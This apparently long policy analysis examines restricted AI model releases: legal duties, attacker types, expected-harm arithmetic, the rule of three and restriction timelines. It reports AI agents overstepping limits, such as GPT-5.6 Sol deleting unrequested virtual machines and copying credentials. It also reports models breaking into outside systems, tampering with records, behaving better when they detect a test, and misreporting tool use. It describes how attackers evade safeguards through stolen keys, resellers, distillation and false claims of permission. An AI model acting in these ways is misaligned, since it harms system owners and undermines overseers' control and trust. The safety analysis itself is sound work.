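Supplying the ten European companies brings the model under the EU AI Act, assuming that it has systemic risk. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice must judge the risk acceptable before supplying them, and must report to the EU's AI Office. Limiting access to vetted users can help justify that judgment but doesn't replace it. The developer could avoid these duties by dropping the ten companies and keeping the model out of the EU altogether. That would leave European defenders worse off, and an attacker who stole a login from an American partner could still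 target European systems.

In California, the developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it gave the companies access. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer could disclose that nobody outside had tested the classifier, and the law would still allow the release. Calling the companies "testers" wouldn't exempt the developer from publishing the report if they mainly used the model to fix their own software. The New York law would have much the same effect from 2027. Both state laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so an equally capable model trained more efficiently could fall outside them.

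The developer could therefore make this release under most of the texts if it justified its choice of users and disclosed enough. That seems right for a few months of defensive work, but what happens afterward is a larger problem.

### No deadline for the missing evidence

None of the texts sets a date by which the developer must test the classifier, open the model or withdraw it, so the same 50 companies could still be using the model with an untested classifier two years later. OpenAI's argument from trust has no time limit, and the state laws require disclosure but don't limit how long a restriction can last. The US executive order of June 2026 limited only the government's period of early access.

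OpenAI's closest equivalent to an exit condition is its rule that it must reassess an existing model after a significant change in how it deploys the model, if the old safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI gives releasing the weights and allowing fine-tuning as examples. Opening the model to everyone should qualify too, because a report that relied on trust in 50 companies provides little evidence about millions of strangers. The rule would make OpenAI look for better evidence before widening access, but not while it kept the restriction.

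The Code of Practice links wider access to monitoring but doesn't specify how much monitoring is needed or what results it must show. Anthropic's risk reports come every three to six months, so the company can regularly revisit a restriction if the reports cover the restricted model. Anthropic's 2024 rule was the most useful of these because it specified a type of evidence, red-teaming, that was required for general release. However, it didn't specify when Anthropic had to do the red-teaming or how well the safeguards had to perform.

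### Should companies leave the exit to judgment?

The best argument for relying on judgment is that tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, and OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the model's training data. OpenAI had to build a replacement test from 20 newer vulnerabilities. If a developer had tied a decision to the original test a year earlier, the score might have been useless by the time the decision had to be made.

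Anthropic had a similar problem with its first policy. It found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The policy also required evaluations every three months, which led staff to test often rather than improve their methods. The company missed one deadline by three days while its teams improved their tests, and recorded this as a failure to follow the policy to the letter. It then extended the interval to six months. A rigid deadline for ending a restriction could be much worse if it led a company to widen access to a model before the safeguards were ready.

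Critics reply that without specifics there is little to hold a company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, calls the new overall structure more sensible than the old one. But it objects that the sections on safeguards don't establish how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The same complaint applies to trust-based access, because OpenAI doesn't say how much abuse would be too much.

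The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite was partly about whether the earlier promise had ever been binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its writer's personal views, predicted that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar promises. A commenter on the post objected that the old text had stated very clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that a promise that depends on competitors is drastically different.

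The commenter has the stronger argument. A company that abandons a specific promise has to do so publicly and explain why, as Anthropic did in February. If it has promised only to use good judgment, outsiders may never be able to tell whether it has lowered its standard.

Leaving a restriction in place indefinitely can also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate defensive work. A developer that never tests its classifier keeps blocking such work without finding out whether it needs to.

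A developer can commit to a date without committing to rigid scores. In the example, it could announce on the first day that outside testers would attack the classifier within 60 days and that it would publish a summary of the results, even if it then kept the model restricted. It could choose the tests later, when it knew which ones were still informative. If it missed the date, it would have to explain why, but nothing would force it to release a model it considered unsafe.

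## Which attackers and which risks limited access removes

OpenAI's framework lets the company defend a limited release by arguing that the people with access won't misuse the model. That argument is strong when the threat is opportunists, people with little skill or commitment who misuse whatever tools are available. It doesn't cover a model that attacks other computers during a test, because no user has to ask for the attack.

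| Threat | How a restriction should help | What has happened | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | They can't sign up, or they fail the checks | Anthropic found nobody using its Mythos models for malicious hacking by August 2026, but attackers had public and open-weight models to use instead | Strong, if public models are clearly weaker |
| Organized criminals | Identity checks and bans keep them out | They stole or bought other people's access to public models; one operation tried to reach an unreleased Claude and failed | Moderate |
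| Insiders at partners | Few people have access, and contracts and monitoring deter them | Artists shared their access to Sora, and LLaMA's weights leaked after a week | Weak for weights, better for hosted models |
| States | Country bans, hand-picked partners and secure weights keep them out | Suspected Russian spies used public Claude models, and Chinese companies copied their answers | Mostly delay |
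| The model's own behavior | Fewer copies run, and staff watch them more closely | Models reached other organizations' systems during security tests | Little |
| Slow social harms | Fewer people use the model | Voice cloning spread through other companies while OpenAI withheld Voice Engine | Postponement only |

### A formula for expected harm

One way to estimate what a restriction achieves is to add up the expected harm from each type of attacker:

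Expected harm = Σ (number with access × chance of attempting × uplift × damage)

Σ means adding the results for all attacker types. The chance of attempting is the share of each type who try to cause harm in a given year. Uplift is how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success, compared with the best tool the attacker could otherwise get. Damage is the average harm from a successful attack.

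Traditional formulas for cyber risk also multiply their factors (threat, vulnerability and impact), so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) instead adds the factors when scoring accounts that Anthropic has banned, so that someone who has built working malware is noticed even if nobody has found a victim yet. Multiplying makes more sense for a release decision, which depends on how much harm to expect.

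All the numbers in this example are invented. A public model has 100 million users, and one in 100,000 of them is an opportunist who attempts a serious attack each year. The model raises the opportunists' chance of success by 2 percentage points, and each success costs $1 million. Another 20 attackers are skilled criminal groups that are certain to try. The model raises their chance of success by 10 percentage points, and each success costs $100 million.

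The developer could instead limit the model to 10,000 vetted staff at partner organizations. Suppose the staff are as likely as anyone else to attempt an attack, and that each partner has a 1 percent annual chance of a compromise that gives one skilled group access.

| Invented figures, per year | Public release | 50 partners | 200 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users with access | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
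| Expected damage from opportunists | $20 million | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Skilled groups with access | 20 | 0.5 on average | 2 on average |
| Expected damage from skilled groups | $200 million | $5 million | $20 million |

The restriction cuts both the number of would-be opportunists and the damage they do ten-thousandfold. It cuts the damage from skilled groups only 40-fold with 50 partners and tenfold with 200. Almost all the remaining harm comes from compromised partners, so after a certain point the developer gains more from checking partners' security than from checking their employees' backgrounds.

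If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance of at least one compromise among n partners is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 39 percent for 50 partners and 87 percent for 200. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 200. This gave many more defenders a better tool, but it also gave attackers more organizations through which they could reach the model.

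Developers don't publish how often partners lose control of their access, so the real rate could be far from 1 percent. The formula also assumes that compromises are independent, which they may not be. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 hackers stole data from at least five security firms through a single supplier, the business-intelligence platform Klue. Security firms are the kind of partner that developers choose. If partners share suppliers, compromises come in clusters, which makes a year with none more likely but a bad year much worse.

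Approved users can also give outsiders access. OpenAI had selected the artists who let strangers use Sora, and an approved researcher may have leaked LLaMA's weights. A background check is meant to find criminals and would probably miss an angry artist or a researcher who believes that models should be freely available.

### Uplift depends on what else is available

Uplift can shrink when public models improve, even if the restricted model doesn't change. Suppose the skilled groups in the example would succeed 30 percent of the time with the restricted model and 20 percent with the best public one, an uplift of 10 percentage points. If a new public model raises the second figure to 29 percent, the uplift falls to 1 point, and the restriction prevents only a tenth as much harm.

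For ordinary hacking, the uplift from a restricted model may already be close to zero. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and left most of the technical work to the models. He carelessly edited his résumé on the server he was attacking from, which gave researchers his full name. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations. Uren thinks the hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a person's own computer.

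Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen the same kind of attack on a larger scale. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on November 24, warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which an AI agent, given rudimentary instructions, found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

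*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses in the attacks the NCSC described were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Restricting Mythos Preview could not have stopped attacks like these, because so many organizations had left known flaws unfixed that the attackers didn't need a model to find unknown ones.

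Open models are further behind on harder skills. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released about two months after Opus 4.5. Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The best models have also kept improving. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on December 1 that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw.

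A developer therefore has to measure uplift separately for each skill. Withholding a model achieves little against routine break-ins if a free model offers the same help, but it may still achieve a lot against attacks that require finding new flaws in well-defended systems.

When risk is measured against the public baseline, however, two competing companies can each point out that their next release is only slightly more dangerous than what the other already sells, while the total risk keeps growing. GPT-2's staged release already showed this problem on a small scale. The marginal comparison measures what one company's restriction achieves, but not whether the level of risk is acceptable.

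### Low skill is less of an obstacle than it was

OpenAI expected GPT-2's staged release to hold back mainly people who lacked the skill to do much with the model. Holding them back matters more now that a model can supply the skill they lack.

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. The attackers' technical skill was weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28). The riskiest accounts stood out more for the use of Claude inside networks the attackers had already broken into, for example to move from one machine to another.

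Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the researchers included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. The weak link between skill and risk is more useful for judging limited access. If it holds generally, keeping millions of unskilled people away from a capable model prevents more harm than it did in 2019, as long as they can't get a similar model elsewhere.

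### Using someone else's account

Criminals can avoid a developer's checks by stealing access from someone who has passed them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

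A stolen key gives a thief free computing power and makes the thief's attacks appear to come from the key's owner. In a trusted-access program, the key could also give the thief the owner's permissions.

Many criminals buy access instead of stealing it. Brokers sell stolen keys to unauthorized resellers, who offer popular models at a discount. Buyers may not get what they paid for. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, connected its customers to a different model, and installed software that stole their logins.

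Criminals have also tried to gain access to restricted models. A Russian-speaking operation that used to target hotel-booking and financial platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet. It tried more than a dozen routes and all failed, but it did steal one AI vendor's keys to several providers' public models.

In the malicious hacking cases Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, it found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable or Mythos. This is the best available evidence that restrictions keep attackers away from the strongest models, but it isn't conclusive. Fable 5 had been public for only about two months by the end of August, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview also shows the restriction didn't keep everyone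 out.

### Country bans and copied answers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies went through proxy services, which resell access to people a developer has barred. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced them as Anthropic banned them.

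The companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. By September, Anthropic had found a much larger effort by Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Stopping one careless criminal is much easier than stopping a large company that has prepared replacement accounts.

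Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Limiting access to a short list of customers therefore seems to have protected those models better than a country ban protected the public ones. But copying public models makes the restriction less effective, because it improves the models available to everyone, and the copies don't inherit Claude's safeguards. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and Uren thinks Qwen 3.6 would have been enough for the Ethiopian hacker.

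Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in presenting their progress as copied. The number of exchanges shows how hard they tried to copy Claude, but not how much of Qwen's ability came from it.

### Spies who can build or borrow a model

States can get around a restriction by building an equivalent model, but few have the resources. The NCSC predicted that until 2027 only "highly capable state actors" would be able to develop their own AI models for hacking, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The others would use whatever was on the market. Restricting a model could therefore hold back a mid-sized intelligence service, even if it did little to hinder the most powerful ones.

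Country bans haven't kept state-linked groups away from public models. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, but its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) reported that four of its ten cases probably originated there. In cases from 2026, suspected Russian spies used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. They had built a system of AI agents that kept modifying their malware until security products no longer detected it.

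Banning such a group from one model may not stop its operation, because attackers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one. A single developer sees only the work done on its own models, and the rest can continue on another company's model or on an open one.

### When the attacker is the model

Restrictions on users have little effect on what a model does unprompted. The Hugging Face break-in was one of several such cases. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

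In the formula, the number with access would become the number of copies running, and the chance of an attempt would depend on the model's training and instructions. A staff-only tier reduces the number of copies, but perhaps not by much, since about 1,200 agents took part in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Testing a model without its safeguards may also raise the chance of an attempt.

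### Friction still deters some attackers

Restricting access to a dangerous model can prevent some attacks without stopping every attacker. Some people won't bother to buy a stolen account, others will get caught, and others will settle for a worse model. Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems. He is probably right that a restriction can't hold forever, but it can still be useful in the meantime.

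According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because the safeguards were degrading the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Its employees chose those models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic thus diverted a well-funded and persistent company from the model it wanted, but the gain depends on how much worse the other models were. Opus 4.6 was poor at writing exploits, but the other company's model may have been better.

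Uren's article also describes police operations against cybercrime, which are a useful comparison for account bans. An international operation disrupted the malware service Bumblebee in May 2024, but the service was back by October. Another service, SystemBC, returned within three months. The security company Proofpoint nevertheless found that such disruptions forced criminals to spend time rebuilding their tools, and made them more suspicious of one another and more selective about their customers. Account bans probably also hinder attackers without stopping them permanently, so a developer has to keep imposing them.

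Friction in getting access mainly makes people less likely to attempt an attack, so it works best on those who aren't very committed. The Ethiopian hacker only had to tell the models that he had permission. An identity check would have been a bigger obstacle for him, since he was careless enough about his identity to leave his résumé on the server, although he might have got around it through a reseller. A state espionage team with a budget and a deadline would treat the same check as a small expense.

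### Slow social harms

Some harms come from many people using a model as its developer intended. Students may stop practicing skills that a chatbot has, employers may hire fewer beginners, and people may stop believing genuine recordings because fake ones are common. Vetting doesn't help, because these harms have no attacker to exclude. The formula doesn't fit them well either, because a whole generation that can't write an essay is a different kind of problem from the private misfortune of one student who never learns.

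Limited access keeps these harms small by limiting the number of users, but the harms grow once the developer opens the model or a competitor releases a similar one. The delay is valuable only if schools, employers and others use it to prepare, and not every bank prepared after OpenAI warned about voice cloning.

A developer can also cause some of these harms without giving anyone access. If it keeps a model in-house and sells the software, designs or legal documents the model produces, people who used to do that work may lose their jobs, just as they would after a public release.

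## What a limited deployment can and cannot show about safety

A developer that restricts access to a model can watch how selected people use it, which may supply the missing safety evidence. Developers of self-driving cars hope to gather evidence in the same way. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes their problem as circular, because only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty is a reason to keep the car off the road. A small deployment is the obvious solution, and how well it works depends mostly on how rare the harm is and who the users are.

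### What real use adds to testing

Models can often tell a test from real use, and they may behave better when they think someone is testing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations.

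Long sessions on real tasks also reveal misbehavior that nobody asked for, including some that a test made of short questions would miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several incidents from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running.

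Expert users can judge whether an answer would work in practice, as software maintainers did when they downgraded many of the flaws that Project Glasswing found. They can also tell a developer how often its safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5's safeguards trigger doesn't measure this because it counts correct blocks and false alarms together, and someone has to review the blocked requests to separate them.

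Estimating how often a classifier wrongly interrupts legitimate use doesn't take many sessions. Suppose partners hold 10,000 legitimate sessions and the classifier interrupts 500 of them. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. A few weeks of limited use could be enough to estimate this rate for those partners, though rare harms take far longer to measure.

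### The rule of three

Suppose each session has the same small chance p of causing an incident, and sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no incidents in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n

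If n independent uses produce no incidents, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the incident rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no incidents would be less than 5 percent.

Suppose a developer's partners complete 500,000 sessions without an incident. The 95% upper bound on the incident rate is then about 3/500,000, or 6 per million sessions. If public use then reaches 100 million sessions a day, the clean record is compatible with anywhere from zero to 600 incidents a day.

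To lower the bound to one incident a day, the developer would need 300 million sessions without an incident. If 10,000 vetted users each held ten sessions a day, that would take more than eight years.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is as safe as the average American driver.

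How many failures are acceptable depends on the harm they cause. A developer could tolerate 600 rude answers a day, but not 600 deleted databases. Even one successful attempt to get help with a biological weapon could be too many.

### Why the bound is weaker than it looks

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers studying a drug's side effects to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. A model's developer should ask similar questions about a limited deployment, and should also ask who the users were.

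**Vetted users rarely attack.** If only 50 of the 500,000 sessions included an attempt to get around the safeguards, and none succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate of attacks is about 6 percent. At that rate, up to 60 of 1,000 daily attempts could succeed after public release. Because vetting excludes likely attackers, better vetting leaves the developer with less evidence about attacks. Anthropic learned of Amazon's method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards only after the model's public launch.

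**Sessions aren't independent.** A company may run the same script thousands of times. If the 500,000 sessions came in groups of 100 near-copies, they would count as only about 5,000 independent sessions, and the bound would rise to 6 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, make the same point about cars, whose successive decisions on one drive are often connected.

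**Some harms go unseen.** If monitoring catches only one incident in ten, the bound is ten times higher. Together with the near-copies, this would raise the bound to 0.6 percent, or 600,000 incidents a day at public scale. Salako and Muhammad found that if logs count a car's failures without recording their type, even an assessor who tries to use them conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI model may also interfere with the records, as some of OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face break-in.

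A clean record applies only to the version that people used, and the system can change afterward. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview without Fable 5's rerouting, so their sessions couldn't show how well the rerouting would withstand attack. Behavior can also shift without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

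### Widening access on a risk budget

Technology companies often release a new feature to a small, random share of users and then increase the share. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) turned this practice into an algorithm in *Balancing Risk and Reward*. The company first sets a budget for the total harm it will accept during the rollout, and decides what chance of exceeding that budget it will accept.

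Suppose a developer releases a feature in five stages and accepts a 5 percent chance of exceeding its limit on total harm. Divided equally, that allows a chance of 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1 percent, per stage. After each stage, an algorithm compares people who have the feature with people who don't, and estimates how much more harm the limit allows. It then calculates the largest next group that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit within that stage's 1 percent. The rollout speeds up if results are good and can stop if they are bad.

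The method assumes that the company picks users at random and that one user's access doesn't affect another's results. Neither assumption holds for a model restricted because of misuse, since developers choose their partners deliberately and a jailbreak that one user posts online helps everyone else. A single catastrophe could also exceed the whole budget before the algorithm had recorded any harm. The method is better suited to frequent, modest harms. For example, a developer could loosen an overcautious classifier for a random 1 percent of public users and check the results before extending the change to more people.

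Bishop and colleagues deal with harms that haven't happened yet. Their method starts with how confident the developer is, before any deployment, that the system will never cause the harm. It then calculates how much future use an incident-free record can justify, under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that confidence. The table shows how much further use 500,000 incident-free sessions would justify for a developer that wants 95 percent confidence of no incidents in the next stage.

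| Initial confidence that the system is free of the fault | Further use justified | In sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past use | 100,000 |
| 82% | 1 times past use | 500,000 |
| 92% | 5 times past use | 2.5 million |
| 95% | 100 times past use | 50 million |

A developer with 92 percent initial confidence could expand in steps. After 2.5 million more clean sessions, it could justify another 15 million, and if those were also clean, another 90 million. But a public launch with 100 million sessions on the first day would be 200 times past use. To justify that launch, the developer would need almost all of its confidence before the trial, and a developer that confident would have had little reason to restrict the model.

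### Forecasting what a small sample misses

A developer can learn more from each request by estimating how likely the model was to give a harmful answer, even if it normally refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability, p, for each request. Among the riskiest requests, −log(−log p) rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest requests in a small sample and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

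Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The line predicts about 4.6 percent for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13 percent for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer would have a warning before seeing any harmful answers.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand problem. But the researchers assumed that later users would send the same mix of requests and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model. Using data from fifty security companies to forecast misuse by the public would violate both assumptions.

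OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids the first problem by using requests from the public. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, kept everything up to the user's latest message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the new model misbehaved in these replies and later compared this with how often it misbehaved after release. When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 percent of the time.

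The simulation's estimates of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming nothing would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from technical differences between the simulation and the live product, which OpenAI says it has since addressed. The researchers acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't show up in a simulation of 1 million.

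A developer with an earlier public product can now use conversations from that product to simulate how a new model will handle ordinary use before any outsider tries it. A limited deployment is therefore more useful for testing what those conversations don't contain, such as new tools and tasks that run for days.

Other work looks for rarer events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collects its harmful answers, and corrects for how much more likely that version was to give them. This takes fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. The field is still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding realistic examples of rare behavior, reports that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects genuine examples by repeated sampling and trains the model on them.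 If a behavior is extremely rare, a developer may not find any examples to train on.

### Paid attacks and safety cases that change

Vetted users rarely attack a model, so developers pay other people to attack it or automate the attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and planned to continue after launch. This testing provides much better evidence about attackers than any number of uneventful partner sessions, but it has a similar statistical limit. Testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Under the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to three successes per 1,000 hours, even if public attackers are no better than the testers. Real attackers also share techniques and improve, so their success rate won't stay constant.

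A developer can plan for this by updating its safety case after release. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then estimates the risk by modeling how many attackers would give up at that level of effort. Suppose a jailbreak takes 40 hours at launch, but someone publishes a technique that cuts this to two. The developer can recalculate the risk and tighten access before anyone has caused harm. This works only if the developer keeps paying people to attack the safeguards and has decided in advance what level of risk would make it act.

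### What developers learned and whether it mattered

Developers have published very different kinds of findings from their restricted phases.

| Restricted phase | What the developer published | Connection to wider access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, research partners | Readers' credibility ratings, detection tests, signs of misuse | OpenAI cited the findings when it released the full model |
| GPT-3, private beta | Types of misuse and the effect of length limits, four months after opening | OpenAI cited better safeguards but no threshold |
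| DALL-E 2, preview | Rates of flagged images and confirmed violations | OpenAI added protections against fake faces before inviting a million people |
| Mythos Preview, Glasswing | Flaws found and patched | Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 relied mainly on tests of its classifiers |
| OpenAI's long-task model, staff only | Failures that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI paused access, then restored it with new monitoring |
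| GPT-5.6 Sol, staff and partners | Misbehavior in simulations and staff use | OpenAI judged the rates low and released the model after government testing |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Fairwind | Outside tests and resistance to jailbreaks | Google said it was adjusting the guardrails after testers' feedback |

The long-task model is the clearest case of a finding that reduced access. DALL-E 2 is the best example of a developer fixing a weakness before admitting more people. In most of the other cases, the findings affected the safeguards or supported a release the developer already wanted. Access eventually widened or resumed in all seven cases, but this may partly reflect what companies choose to publish, because a developer that discovers a serious problem can delay a model without announcing why.

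A finding is hard to judge without a threshold, as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI simulated its staff's coding work and predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real staff use showed a similar increase. OpenAI considered the absolute rate low and warned that staff use isn't a direct measure of safety outside the company. Both statements are reasonable, but neither specifies what rate would have delayed the release.

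Developers could also publicly check their forecasts against what happens after release. OpenAI publishes expected misbehavior rates before release, but it couldn't make a fair comparison for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation in the meantime. Keeping a copy of the old method would solve this.

### Which claims a limited deployment can support

| Claim | Support from limited use | What else would help |
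|---|---|---|
| The classifier wrongly blocks about 5 percent of these partners' work | Strong | Human review of blocked requests |
| The model damages partners' files in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions | Strong after about 3,000 varied, well-monitored sessions without damage | Reports from the partners themselves |
| The public will have the same experience as the partners | Weak | A stage with randomly chosen members of the public |
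| Serious unprompted harm happens in fewer than 1 in 100 million sessions | Weak | Rare-event estimates and limits on what the model can reach |
| Determined attackers can't get past the safeguards | Almost none | Paid attacks on the version the public will get |
| The next version will be as safe | None by itself | New tests of that version |

Developers usually restrict access because they lack evidence that the safeguards would withstand determined attackers. During a two-month deployment to partners, a developer could also pay outsiders to attack the planned public version with its classifiers switched on. It would then learn from the partners whether the safeguards are too strict and from the attackers whether they are too weak.

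## How long restrictions last and what ends them

Developers have restricted access for 13 to 525 days while collecting safety evidence. The table covers the best-documented restrictions since GPT-2, each measured from the day the developer announced the model or its limited preview to the day the public or paying customers could use it.

| Model | Start | Opening | Days | Stated reason for opening |
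|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | 264 | Little more convincing than the version already public; no strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-3 | June 11, 2020 | November 18, 2021 | 525 | Progress with safeguards |
| DALL-E 2 | April 6, 2022 | September 28, 2022 | 175 | Better safety systems and lessons from real use |
| Sora | February 15, 2024 | December 9, 2024 | 298 | To give society time to develop norms and safeguards |
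| Voice Engine | March 29, 2024 | Voice cloning still restricted on December 5, 2026 | 981 so far | None yet |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | 63 | Safeguards now robust enough |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 13 | US government approval |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 13 | No specific result; Google had been adjusting the guardrails |

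Some of these dates are debatable. OpenAI's partners were already testing Voice Engine in late 2023. OpenAI's timeline lists the first DALL-E 2 preview in March 2022, but it also lists the July paid beta in June, so it seems to run a month early. Silicon Republic's *DALL-E is now available to everyone without a waitlist* (2022) dates the unveiling to April. Fable 5 went offline three days after its release because of the government's order, and counting to its return on July 1 gives 85 days instead of 63.

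The sample is also small and hand-picked. It omits LLaMA, whose restriction ended with a leak after seven days, and models that never became widely available, such as Voicebox and VALL-E 2, so it favors restrictions that a developer chose to end. Of the seven restrictions that ended, the three that ended in 2026 were the shortest. If the order were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 35, but that figure means little for hand-picked cases. The cases also differ in kind. GPT-3 was OpenAI's first commercial language model, while Argon was a nearly finished product whose wider launch Google had already promised.

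### Two clocks

The length of the Mythos restriction depends on whether it is counted until the public gets a Mythos-class model or until it gets the model's most dangerous skills. The public got a Mythos-class model after 63 days. But on December 5, 2026, after 242 days, Anthropic still offered these models' advanced cybersecurity and biology skills only to vetted users. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

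The gap between the two timelines was even wider for Voice Engine. ChatGPT users could hear its preset voices six months before OpenAI announced the model, but more than three years later they still can't use it to clone a voice.

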